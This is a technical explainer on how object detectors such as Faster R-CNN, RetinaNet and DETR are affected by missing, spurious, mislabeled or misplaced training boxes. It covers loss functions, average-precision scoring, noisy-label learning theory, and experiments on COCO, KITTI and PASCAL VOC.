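# How object detectors degrade when training boxes are missing, spurious, mislabeled or misplaced

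## How boxes train a detector and how accuracy is scored

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming it. Driver-assistance systems use it to find pedestrians, and radiology tools use it to find lesions. A detector is a neural network that learns the task from example images in which people or other programs have drawn the boxes. Annotators sometimes overlook people at the back of a crowd, draw a box around a picture of a truck on a road sign, choose the wrong name for an object or put a box's edges in the wrong place. Someone can also make these errors on purpose to sabotage a detector. The effect of an error depends on how training uses the boxes and how researchers score the finished detector.

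Each training annotation, or box, consists of a class name and four numbers that give the centre, width and height. Nobody annotates the background, and training treats every part of the image without a box as empty. Yang, Liang and Carin criticise this assumption in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020), because the lack of a box often means only that an annotator missed something.

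### Candidate regions and label assignment

Most detectors start from a large set of preset rectangles, called anchors, that tile the image in various sizes and shapes. The detector predicts what each anchor contains and how to correct its edges. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine anchors at every position of a coarse grid, about 20,000 in total for a 1000 × 600 pixel image. Training drops the anchors that cross the image's edge, which leaves about 6,000.

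Training requires deciding which of these regions count as objects, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. Identical rectangles have an IoU of 1, and rectangles that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Even small shifts lower the value considerably. Shifting a copy of a 100 × 100-pixel square 20 pixels to the right leaves the two sharing 80 × 100 pixels out of 120 × 100, an IoU of 0.67. Shifting it 20 pixels down as well lowers the IoU to 0.47.

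Label assignment is the rule that turns overlaps into training labels. Faster R-CNN applies one such rule in each of its two stages. The first stage only separates objects from background. It labels an anchor as an object if its IoU with some box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that box better. It labels an anchor as background if its IoU is below 0.3 with every box, and anchors in between are not used in training. One box therefore usually produces several object anchors. The first stage passes about 2,000 promising regions, called proposals, to the second stage, which classifies them. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) set the rule for this stage, in which a proposal with an IoU of 0.5 or more takes the class of the box it overlaps, and proposals below that supply the background examples.

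### The two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Girshick's loss for one region has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_u + \lambda\,[u \ge 1]\,L_{box}$$

Here $u$ is the class that label assignment gave the region, with 0 for background, and $p_u$ is the network's predicted probability for that class. The first term is the classification loss, which is 0.11 when $p_u$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p_u$ is 0.1.

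The second term is the box-regression loss, which the bracket sets to zero for background regions because they have no box to fit. It compares the four corrections the network predicts (two shifts of the centre and two changes of size, all relative to the region) with the four that would move the region exactly onto the annotated box. The loss grows with the square of the error when the error is small, and linearly beyond a set size. Girshick chose this form because it is less sensitive to outliers than a squared error, which limits the influence of any one badly misplaced box on training.

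### Three ways to handle the background

Few candidate regions contain objects, and detectors differ most in how they handle the regions that don't. This matters when boxes are missing, because deleting a box adds its regions to those treated as background.

The first stage of Faster R-CNN trains on 256 anchors drawn at random from each image, at most half of them objects. If an image has 20 object anchors, the other 236 are drawn from nearly 6,000 background anchors, so each of those has roughly a 4% chance of being used in a given pass. An object that has lost its box therefore seldom reaches the first-stage loss. The second stage samples 64 proposals per image in Girshick's set-up, a quarter of them objects. Sampling gives less certain protection against missing boxes here, since proposals tend to lie on real objects whether or not those have boxes. The effect also depends on which proposals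 can be sampled as background. Girshick used only those with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with some box, so a proposal on an unannotated object that stood apart from every box was never used to train the second stage. For the COCO dataset, Ren and colleagues reduced the lower limit to 0, which allowed such proposals to be sampled.

RetinaNet, the one-stage detector that Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), has no proposal step and no sampling. It classifies about 100,000 anchors per image directly, with an IoU of 0.5 as the bar for objects and anything under 0.4 as background, and every anchor outside the gap between the two enters the loss. To keep the easy background from swamping everything else, Lin and colleagues multiply the classification loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the assigned label:

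$$FL(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the assigned label and $\gamma$ is 2 in their main experiments (they also weight objects and background differently, which does not affect the comparison here). Consider a dog whose box is missing. The network is 90% sure that it sees a dog, the label is background, so $p_t$ is 0.1 and the loss is 1.87. A patch of sky that the network correctly holds to be background with 99% certainty has a loss of about 0.000001. Under the plain logarithmic loss the dog would weigh some 230 times as much as the sky. Under the focal loss it weighs nearly two million times as much. Lin and colleagues remark themselves that their loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which would play down the examples that fit worst.

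Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, conclude from this difference in training that two-stage detectors are naturally more robust to missing boxes. Their argument about the mechanism is convincing, but it covers only one kind of error and does not settle how whole detectors compare. When Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) mixed all the common errors together in *Universal Noise Annotation*, the one-stage models did better.

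DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), uses neither anchors nor IoU thresholds. The network outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image. An algorithm then pairs each annotated box with exactly one prediction, choosing the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. A pair's cost is lower when the prediction gives the box's class a higher probability and when the two rectangles are closer together. Every unpaired prediction is trained to output "no object", and DETR divides the weight of that loss term by ten. Deleting a box therefore mostly turns one prediction into a wrong "no object" example at a tenth of the normal weight, whereas in an anchor-based detector it would mislabel a whole cluster of regions.

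### Four kinds of error

Ryoo and colleagues sort annotation errors into four types, and the types reach different parts of the loss.

A box is missing when a real object has no annotation. Training treats the object's regions as background, so the classification loss pushes their object scores down. The box loss loses an example but receives no incorrect target.

A spurious box is an annotation where there is no object of the named class. Training treats nearby regions as positive examples of that class, so the classification loss raises their scores for it and the box loss fits their predicted edges to the spurious box.

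A class flip gives a correctly placed box the wrong class label. Label assignment by overlap works as before, and the first stage of Faster R-CNN is unaffected because it only separates objects from background. The flip mainly affects the classification loss. In a detector like RetinaNet, which has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, it corrupts two targets, because the true class is trained toward "no" and the false one toward "yes". The box loss barely changes. Girshick's detector predicts a separate set of box corrections for each class, so a flip trains the wrong set on correct coordinates, while RetinaNet shares one set among all classes.

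Jitter is a random displacement or resizing of a box that keeps its class. Small shifts affect only the box loss, but larger ones also change the assignment. Take the 100-pixel square again, with its annotation 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. A proposal that frames the object perfectly now has an IoU of 0.47 with the annotation. RetinaNet would ignore an anchor in that position, and the second stage of Faster R-CNN would treat the proposal as background. DETR has no IoU threshold, so it will usually match the same prediction to the shifted box, and only the target edges move.

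### Precision, recall and average precision

A trained detector outputs a list of boxes for each image, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. The evaluation program takes one class at a time, sorts all detections of that class across the test set by score, and works down the list. A detection is correct if its IoU with a real object reaches a set threshold and no higher-ranked detection has matched the same object. Otherwise it is a false alarm. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real objects found so far.

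Suppose the test images contain four dogs and the detector returns five detections:

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the precision at a given recall is the best value at that recall or any higher one, which smooths out the dips. Here that precision is 1.00 for the first quarter of the recall axis, 0.75 for the next two quarters, and 0 for the last, because the detector never finds the fourth dog. AP is therefore 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.625. COCO's evaluation code samples the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall levels and would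 give 0.629.

Only the order of the scores affects AP. Halving all five scores leaves AP at 0.625. Lowering only the first false alarm's score, from 0.90 to 0.50, moves it to rank 4 and raises AP to 0.75. Raising that score to 0.99 instead lowers AP to 0.56. A training error that lowers a detector's confidence overall can therefore leave AP unchanged, and missing boxes have roughly this effect. Ryoo and colleagues observed lower scores after training on noisy boxes and warn that AP may not fully reflect the drop.

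The halving could still matter to someone using the detector. A user who acts only on detections that score above 0.5 would get four from the table, three of them right, before the halving and none after it. The benchmark is also affected, though less, because Lin and colleagues discard detections that score under 0.05 before ranking, so a large enough fall in confidence shortens the list. AP also depends on the order across the entire test set, so if scores fall more for distant dogs than for near ones, the ranking and AP both change.

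Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, though COCO papers often call it simply "AP". AP50 sets the IoU threshold at 0.5. AP50:95 is the mean over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and penalizes imprecise boxes much more. Suppose a detector found every object with no false alarms and drew boxes of the right size, but placed each one 20 pixels too far to the right on objects 100 pixels wide. Every box would have an IoU of 0.67, which passes only four of the ten thresholds, so the detector's AP50 would be 100% and its AP50:95 would be 40%. Ren and colleagues' detector scored 42.1% on AP50 and 21.5% on AP50:95 on the same COCO test images.

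Those figures are on a scale from 0 to 100, as in most papers. A loss can be given in points on that scale or as a percentage of the clean score, which is the score a detector reaches with the original annotations. A detector that drops from 40 to 36 loses 4 points, or 10 per cent of its clean score. One that drops from 20 to 16 also loses 4 points, but 20 per cent of its clean score. From here on, "points" refers to the first measure and "per cent of the clean score" to the second.

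### The datasets

Three datasets recur in the experiments. PASCAL VOC is the oldest and smallest of those that cover general objects. Its 2007 edition has 20 classes and about 5,000 training images. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that VOC images contain fewer than three objects on average, so that training set has no more than about 15,000 boxes. Many researchers add the 2012 edition's images.

COCO's detection benchmark has 80 classes. Ren and colleagues trained on its original 80,000 training images, while Carion and colleagues used the 2017 split, with 118,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. Carion and colleagues report seven objects per image, so the 2017 training set would contain a little over 800,000 boxes. One per cent of its images is then about 1,200 images and 8,000 boxes, and readers can easily confuse the two counts when a paper gives only a percentage. The third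 dataset, KITTI, contains street scenes filmed from a moving car. It is far smaller than COCO, and its benchmark covers cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

None of these datasets is free of errors. Yang and colleagues show VOC images where people and bottles have no box, and COCO images where people have none. Ryoo and colleagues describe company logos labeled "apple" as common in COCO. The clean score in an experiment therefore already includes the effect of whatever errors the annotators left, and researchers inject further errors into the same data.

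## What theory predicts for random and for deliberate label errors

Learning theorists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s, mostly for classifiers that give each example a single label. Much of their work also applies to a detector's classification loss, because label assignment turns every image into thousands of classification examples. Most of it does not cover box jitter, which mainly changes the targets of the box loss, where errors biased in one direction do not average out.

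### Random deletion lowers scores and keeps their order

Suppose a researcher deletes boxes at random, each with the same probability $r$. Take a candidate region that shows a dog with probability $p$, judging by everything visible in it. After the deletion, the region has the label "dog" only if it shows a dog and that dog's box survived. Deletion does not depend on the picture, so the two probabilities multiply:

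$$q = (1-r)\,p$$

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved this for any yes-or-no classifier trained on an incomplete set of positive examples and unlabeled ones.

A network trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss learns $q$, not $p$. If the label is "dog" with probability $q$ and the network outputs $s$, the expected loss is $-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s=q$. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that, with unlimited data, every strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is smallest only when the output equals the label's probability) also leads to the probabilities of the noisy labels.

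With $r=0.4$, a region with $p=0.8$ therefore scores 0.48. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order and AP stay the same, as in the earlier example with five detections. But a fixed threshold of 0.5 now keeps only objects with $p$ above 0.83, and none once $r$ reaches 0.5. Elkan and Noto lower the threshold along with the scores, from 0.5 to $0.5(1-r)$, which is 0.3 here. This doesn't require knowing $r$ in advance, because the classifier's average score on held-out labeled objects estimates $1-r$, provided those objects are unmistakable. In a synthetic test where only 20% of the positive points had labels, so that $1-r$ was 0.2, 20 held-out points gave an estimate of 0.193.

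RetinaNet's focal loss is not strictly proper, so its ideal output differs from the label probability $q$. With $\gamma=2$ and no class weights, minimizing the expected loss gives an ideal output of 0.63 when $q=0.8$ and 0.49 when $q=0.48$. The ideal output still increases with $q$, so ranking by output gives the same order as ranking by $q$.

Sampling also changes the scores. In the earlier example of Faster R-CNN's first stage, training used every object anchor but only about one background anchor in 25, which multiplies the odds of an object label by 25. Odds of 0.48 to 0.52 become about 23 to 1, which is a score of 0.96. With complete boxes the score would have been 0.99. So deleting boxes should barely lower first-stage scores, at least for regions that look like objects.

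These predictions assume that every object has the same chance of keeping its label, whatever it looks like, which Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random." Deleting boxes uniformly at random satisfies this assumption. Human annotation probably doesn't, since, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes, labeled examples are often the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Suppose annotators miss 10% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones. A distant figure with $p=0.9$ then scores $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, while a blurred nearby shape with $p=0.5$ scores $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The detector ranks the nearby shape above the distant figure, even though the distant figure is more likely to be a person, and this lowers AP.

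### Class flips and the vote among names

Now suppose the researcher leaves every box in place but renames a share $f$ of them, each time picking one of the other $K-1$ classes at random. Ignoring background for the moment, the probability that a region carries the name $k$ becomes

$$q_k=(1-f)\,p_k+\frac{f}{K-1}(1-p_k)=\frac{f}{K-1}+\left(1-\frac{fK}{K-1}\right)p_k$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class and region, and the factor in front of $p_k$ is positive as long as $f$ is below $(K-1)/K$. Below that limit, the noisy probabilities keep the order of the true ones. The limit is 95% for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 98.75% for the 80 of COCO. It is this high because the right name only has to be more common than each wrong name separately. With 20 classes and 90% of the names wrong, dogs are still called "dog" 10% of the time, while each of the 19 wrong names is used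 only 4.7% of the time.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that a classifier trained on labels flipped at random, with every wrong class equally likely, approaches the best achievable accuracy, provided its probability estimates converge to the right values as the data grow. Some kinds of deep network meet this condition. They also trained image classifiers on two ten-class datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and accuracy fell very slowly until the flip rate neared the theoretical limit of 90%.

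The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and the amount of data matters most when the flip rate is near the limit. With 100 dog boxes and a flip rate of 90%, about 10 keep the name "dog" and each of the 19 wrong names gets about 5. Chance can easily give one of those wrong names as many boxes as "dog". With 10,000 boxes, the counts are about 1,000 and 470, and the gap is too large for chance to close.

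Label flips are much more harmful when they favor one wrong class. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the general condition for tolerating label noise, proved for certain losses and for classes that do not overlap: each wrong label must be less frequent than the right one. If all mislabeled trucks are labeled as cars, the limit for trucks is 50%, however many other classes there are. When classes overlap, uneven noise can do damage well below that limit. If annotators mistake the first of two classes for the second 30% of the time and the second for the first 10% of the time, a region that belongs to the second class with probability $p$ carries that label with probability $0.3+0.6p$, which exceeds one half once $p$ exceeds one third. On regions just above that point, the classifier picks the second class and is wrong two times out of three, when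 picking the first would be wrong only one time in three. This matches the two-class formula that Priebe and colleagues quote, in which these rates can double the error.

Mislabeling affects AP differently from the vote. If someone renames a random 60% of trucks as cars, an ideal detector scores a clear truck 0.4 as a truck and 0.6 as a car, so a user who takes the highest-scoring name for each object gets a car. AP for trucks does not change, because all truck scores shrink by the same factor, as they do under deletion. AP for cars falls, because clear trucks now rank above every car with a probability below 0.6.

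### What the background class changes

Most regions show background, and background has no box that anyone could rename. Let $P$ be the probability that a region shows an object of any class. Renaming moves probability only among the object classes, which gives

$$q_k=\left(1-\frac{fK}{K-1}\right)p_k+\frac{f}{K-1}P$$

The added term was constant before, but now it grows with $P$. It is larger for a region that certainly holds some object than for one that may be empty, so the ranking of regions is only approximately preserved. With KITTI's three classes and $f=0.4$, the formula becomes $q_k=0.4p_k+0.2P$. A region that holds a pedestrian with probability 0.6 and is otherwise empty then gets a pedestrian score of 0.36. A region that holds a pedestrian with probability 0.45 and otherwise a cyclist gets 0.38, so it now ranks above the first.

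The effect shrinks quickly as the number of classes $K$ grows. Two regions can swap only if the gap between their true probabilities is smaller than $f/(K-1-fK)$ times the gap between their values of $P$. At $f=0.4$ that multiplier is 0.5 for three classes, 0.036 for 20 and 0.009 for 80, so the reshuffling should be barely noticeable on COCO, which has 80 classes.

Background also gains relative to every object class within a region. If a region is a dog with probability 0.6 and otherwise empty, flipping 40% of class names leaves "dog" at 0.36 and background at 0.40. Background then scores higher, even though $f$ is far below the 95% limit. More generally, if the region is a dog with probability $p$ and otherwise empty, "dog" scores higher only while $f$ is below $1-(1-p)/p$, which is a third at $p=0.6$ and three quarters at $p=0.8$. Deletion has the same effect because background receives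 whatever the object classes lose. The region that scored 0.48 now has 0.52 for background.

Random spurious boxes fit the same scheme. If each background region receives a false box with probability $b$ and a random class name, $q_k$ rises by $(b/K)(1-P)$, and this time it rises more in emptier regions. The increase is tiny, because seven spurious boxes in a COCO image, as many as there are real ones, would match well under 1% of RetinaNet's 100,000 anchors even if each matched dozens.

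### Treating unboxed regions as unknown

Lowering the threshold repairs the scores after training. Yang and colleagues try to repair them during training, by changing the loss in the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Let $\pi$ be the share of regions that really are objects, and let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be the loss a region incurs if its label is "object" or "background". With complete boxes, training would minimize

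$$R=\pi\,E_{obj}[\ell^+]+(1-\pi)\,E_{bg}[\ell^-]$$

where $E_{obj}$ and $E_{bg}$ are averages over true objects and true background. The boxes supply examples for $E_{obj}$. Nothing supplies clean examples for $E_{bg}$, because regions without boxes are a mixture of background and missed objects. The average over all regions, however, is a mixture in known proportions:

$$E_{all}[\ell^-]=\pi\,E_{obj}[\ell^-]+(1-\pi)\,E_{bg}[\ell^-]$$

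Solving for the background term and substituting it gives the positive-unlabeled risk:

$$R=\pi\,E_{obj}[\ell^+]+E_{all}[\ell^-]-\pi\,E_{obj}[\ell^-]$$

The first term raises the scores of objects. The middle term treats every region as background, including the objects, and the last term corrects for that error. The correction uses boxed objects to represent the missed ones, so the method needs uniform deletion, just as Elkan and Noto's lemma does.

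For example, suppose 10% of regions are objects, and the classifier scores objects at 0.9 and background at 0.1. The loss is 2.30 for an object labeled as background and 0.105 for background labeled correctly. If every region is labeled as background, the average loss is 0.325. Subtracting 0.1 × 2.30 leaves 0.095, which is the contribution of the true background regions.

The subtracted term can drive the total loss below zero. A flexible network can memorize the boxed objects and push their scores toward 1, which makes $\ell^-$ on those objects grow without bound. Yang and colleagues adopt an existing fix that sets the difference of the last two terms to zero whenever it is negative, since a true background loss cannot be negative.

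The derivation also assumes an average over all regions, including boxed objects. A detector's unboxed regions contain a smaller share of objects, so if training averages over those alone, subtracting the full $\pi E_{obj}[\ell^-]$ overcorrects. When a share $r$ of the boxes is missing, the correct amount to subtract is about $r\pi E_{obj}[\ell^-]$.

The method also requires $\pi$, which changes as the first stage learns to propose better regions. Yang and colleagues estimate it as the share of sampled proposals that score at least 0.5, smoothed over successive images. On PASCAL VOC with 40%, 50% and 60% of boxes deleted, the estimate rose during training and settled slightly above the best value they found by hand. This rise fits the calculation above, in which sampling keeps first-stage scores high. Without sampling, an ideal classifier would give no region a score above 0.5 once half the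 boxes are gone, and the estimate would stay at zero.

If boxes are deleted uniformly at random, the ordinary loss produces the right ranking given unlimited data, and the positive-unlabeled risk can only correct the scores. Any gain in AP from using that risk must then come from the effects of finite data or from details of training.

### Random noise against a deliberate adversary

The tolerance for random errors does not depend on knowing which labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a learner with a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, one of them correct. Each example's yes-or-no label flips independently with the same probability $\eta$, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of examples disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other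 way round:

$$d(1-\eta)+(1-d)\eta=\eta+d(1-2\eta)$$

If binary labels are flipped at random with probability $\eta$, the correct rule disagrees with them at rate $\eta$. A rule with error above $e$ disagrees more often by at least $e(1-2\eta)$, so the two can be told apart with enough examples as long as $\eta$ is below one half. The number of examples proven sufficient grows with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which makes it 25 times the noise-free number at a noise rate of 40%, 100 times at 45% and 2,500 times at 49%.

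Angluin and Laird also show how the result fails when the noise depends on the example. Suppose two items both belong to the class. Item a makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while item b makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%, under the limit. But the correct rule, which accepts both items, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the wrong rule that accepts only b disagrees with 47.2%.

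Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replaced chance with an adversary. Each example is honest with probability $1-\beta$. Otherwise an adversary who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner supplies any example with any label. They proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below $e$ on every distribution once

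$$\beta\ge\frac{e}{1+e}$$

For $e=0.05$ the limit is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose the learner does not know whether "car" includes taxis but not pickups, or pickups but not taxis. Ordinary cars make up 95% of the true cars, and the disputed kind that belongs makes up the other 5%. Of 10,000 examples labeled "car", the adversary supplies 476. If taxis belong, the 9,524 honest examples include 476 taxis, and the adversary adds 476 pickups. If pickups belong, the honest examples include the pickups, and the adversary adds the taxis. The adversary does the same with the examples labeled "not a car". The learner therefore receives the same examples in both cases, and however it classifies the disputed vehicles, it can be wrong on 5% of the cars.

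More data cannot help, because the two situations produce every kind of example in the same proportions. Even slightly below the limit, learning takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a lower bound on the number needed, of order $e/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the distance to the limit and $d$ now measures the complexity of the class of rules. Dividing $\Delta$ by ten multiplies the first term by 100.

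Kearns and Li's adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt. Someone who edits a finished dataset can, and that is more powerful. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, set out the known limits for fixed yes-or-no rules: the best guaranteed error is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ when chance picks the corrupted examples and $2\eta$ when the adversary picks them, with $\eta$ now the corrupted share. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out how much lower the error can go if the rule may answer with a probability instead of a firm yes or no. For a corrupted share of 4.8% the limits are:

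| What the adversary does | Firm answers | Probabilistic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces examples that chance picked | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Picks examples and replaces them | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Picks examples and changes only their labels | 9.5% | 4.8% |

Renaming existing boxes corresponds most closely to the last row. To see where that row's limit comes from, suppose two possible rules disagree on 9.5% of the examples. An adversary who relabels half of those leaves their labels split 50:50, whichever rule is correct. A firm answer can then be wrong on all 9.5%, while a coin toss is wrong on half of them. Blanc also shows that firm answers can do nearly as well as probabilistic ones when no single example recurs often in the data, as is usual with photographs.

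These figures are also upper limits on the damage. Given enough data and unlimited computing time, the firm rule that disagrees with the fewest labels reaches the values in the "Firm answers" column, so an adversary who controls 1% of the labels cannot push its error much above 2%. Random flips at the same rate would leave no lasting error.

### Where detectors depart from the assumptions

The independence assumption fails first, because deleting one box changes the labels of a cluster of regions at once. The formula $q=(1-r)p$ still holds under clustering because it describes averages, but the sample-size results do not. COCO's training images contain nearly 12 billion RetinaNet anchors but only about 800,000 boxes, and the number of independent labels is much closer to the number of boxes.

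Even when boxes are deleted at random, the effective deletion rate for region labels varies with the scene. In a crowd, an anchor on a person whose box was deleted may still overlap a neighbor's box enough to keep the label "person". If the person is isolated, every anchor around them becomes background or drops out of training. Because the rate varies, Elkan and Noto's lemma no longer guarantees that the order of the scores is preserved.

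The theory also doesn't fully describe how neural networks learn. Angluin and Laird's learner searches for the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels, a search they prove can be intractable even for very simple rules. Detectors are instead trained by gradient descent on a smooth loss, which isn't guaranteed to find that rule. Priebe and colleagues' theorem does cover some networks, but only classifiers with one label per input, and only as the data grow without limit. A large network can also memorize a finite training set, including its wrong labels, and one that memorized every missing box as background would not output $(1-r)p$. Detectors seem not to memorize missing boxes this completely, since Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, found that a detector still gave fairly high scores to unboxed objects in its own training images.

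The limits for deliberate corruption are worst cases over all data distributions, and they concern the error of yes-or-no answers rather than AP. An attacker who contributes boxes to a dataset rarely knows the rest of the data or the internal state of the training run, and may do far less damage than Kearns and Li's adversary. A real network is also not the best possible learner, so keeping corruption below the ceiling does not guarantee that it reaches the target error. Poisoning 4.8% of the boxes could cause errors in more than 5% of a given detector's answers or in almost none.

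## Experiments that inject each error type separately

With unlimited data, errors spread evenly at random should barely disturb a detector's ranking. Because training sets are finite, researchers have measured how much the errors reduce accuracy. They take a dataset with good annotations, corrupt a chosen share of the training boxes in one way, train a detector, and score it on test images with unaltered annotations. Three studies have each tested every error type within a single set-up. All three found that class flips reduce accuracy substantially. Their results for the other types differ more, largely because each team generated its errors differently.

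### Faster R-CNN on COCO

Ryoo and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO for a standard 12 epochs, or passes through the training images. With the original annotations the detector reached an AP50:95 of 37.4. They then corrupted 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the annotations with a single error type and trained again.

To flip classes, they replaced a box's label with another class chosen uniformly at random. They removed annotations to create missing boxes, and added boxes of a random class at a random position to create spurious ones. For jitter, they judged the shifts in earlier research too strong, so they devised a milder procedure and put its details in a supplement. This choice affects how jitter ranks against the other error types, since the harm depends on how far the boxes move as well as on how many move.

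| Corrupted share | Class flips | Jitter | Missing boxes | Spurious boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.5 (−0.9) | 37.0 (−0.4) | 37.1 (−0.3) | 37.1 (−0.3) |
| 10% | 36.0 (−1.4) | 36.6 (−0.8) | 36.8 (−0.6) | 36.9 (−0.5) |
| 15% | 35.7 (−1.7) | 35.7 (−1.7) | 36.4 (−1.0) | 36.6 (−0.8) |
| 20% | 35.0 (−2.4) | 35.4 (−2.0) | 36.1 (−1.3) | 36.5 (−0.9) |

At 20% noise, the losses are 6.4, 5.3, 3.5 and 2.4 per cent of the clean score, from left to right in the table, all small next to the share of corrupted annotations. The error types rank in the same order at every noise level, except that missing and spurious boxes tie at 5% and flips and jitter tie at 15%. This consistency matters because the table gives one score per setting with no margin of error, and some gaps are only a tenth or two of a point.

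Ryoo and colleagues also examined the detectors trained at 20% with TIDE, a program that sorts a detector's mistakes into kinds and calculates how many points of AP50 the detector would gain if each kind disappeared. The main kinds are these:

| Training annotations | AP50 | Wrong class | Poorly placed box | False alarm on background | Missed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.1 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
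| Class flips | 55.7 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Jitter | 55.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Missing boxes | 57.0 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Spurious boxes | 57.2 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

No column moves by more than a point, so no error type dramatically changes the detector's pattern of mistakes. Class flips have the widest effect, increasing confusion between classes, missed objects and poorly placed boxes. Although a flipped box has correct edges, it probably worsens box placement because it trains the wrong class's box corrections and takes an example away from the right class.

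### Cars on KITTI

Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, used a much smaller set-up. They trained a light one-stage detector from scratch on 5,985 KITTI images and tested it on 1,122 others held out from KITTI's training set, because the official test annotations are not public. They report AP for cars only, at the benchmark's "moderate" difficulty. With clean training labels, the detector scored 0.629. The table gives the scores when each error occurred with a probability of 25% or 50%, with the loss in points on the 0–100 scale in brackets.

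| Error type | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Class flips (whole images) | 0.506 (−12.3) | 0.385 (−24.4) |
| Jitter | 0.577 (−5.2) | 0.502 (−12.7) |
| Spurious boxes (at most one per image) | 0.560 (−6.9) | 0.587 (−4.2) |
| Missing boxes | 0.593 (−3.6) | 0.518 (−11.1) |

The percentages mean different things in different rows, as Chadwick and Newman warn. For missing boxes and jitter, each box had a 25% or 50% chance of corruption. For spurious boxes, each image had that chance of receiving one extra box of random size, position and class. If each image has five annotated objects, a 50% chance of one extra box adds on average one spurious box per ten real ones, or 10% by the measure used for missing boxes. Some of the extra boxes were also labeled as classes other than "car", and the score covers only cars.

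Their flips were harsher than those on COCO. With the given probability, every box in an image took the name of the next class on a fixed list, so mislabeled cars always got the same wrong name. This is the lopsided kind of noise, with a theoretical limit of 50%. At that limit, half of all cars have the wrong name, and half the objects of the class before "car" on the list are labeled as cars. The losses of 20% and 39% of the clean score are therefore not comparable with the 6.4% that Ryoo and colleagues measured for evenly spread flips at 20%.

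The spurious-box scores rise from 0.560 to 0.587 when the number of spurious boxes doubles. There is no obvious reason why more false boxes would help, so the most likely explanation is variation between training runs. If so, two runs can differ by nearly 3 points by chance.

By that standard, the 1.6-point difference between jitter and missing boxes at 25% is uninformative, but the losses from class flips are far too large to be due to chance.

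### YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN on three smaller datasets

*Every human makes mistakes* (Michielsen, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers more detectors and datasets. In the main experiment, Michielsen trained YOLOv8, a popular one-stage detector, on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 17,125 images and 40,138 boxes. The thesis also includes YOLOv8 results on VisDrone, a set of 7,019 drone photographs with 381,964 mostly small boxes, and on 1,116 brain scans with 1,166 annotated tumors, as well as Faster R-CNN results on VOC. Michielsen used three quarters of each dataset for training and increased the corruption in steps of 10% up to 50%.

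Michielsen ran YOLOv8 on VOC three times per setting and all other combinations once, and therefore advises caution about the thesis's conclusions on dataset size, object size and the difference between the two detectors.

The thesis's method of choosing boxes to corrupt also affects its results. For deletions, flips and jitter, the program first picks an image at random and then a box within it. In any one draw, a dog alone in a photograph is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as a given chair in a room with ten annotated objects. The deletion counts fit this. The first 10% of deletions removed 161 cats and 126 chairs, but by 50% the totals were 678 cats and 778 chairs, presumably because cats tend to appear alone and the program used them up early. At a nominal corruption rate of 10%, a much larger share of boxes is therefore corrupted in images with few objects than in crowded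 ones.

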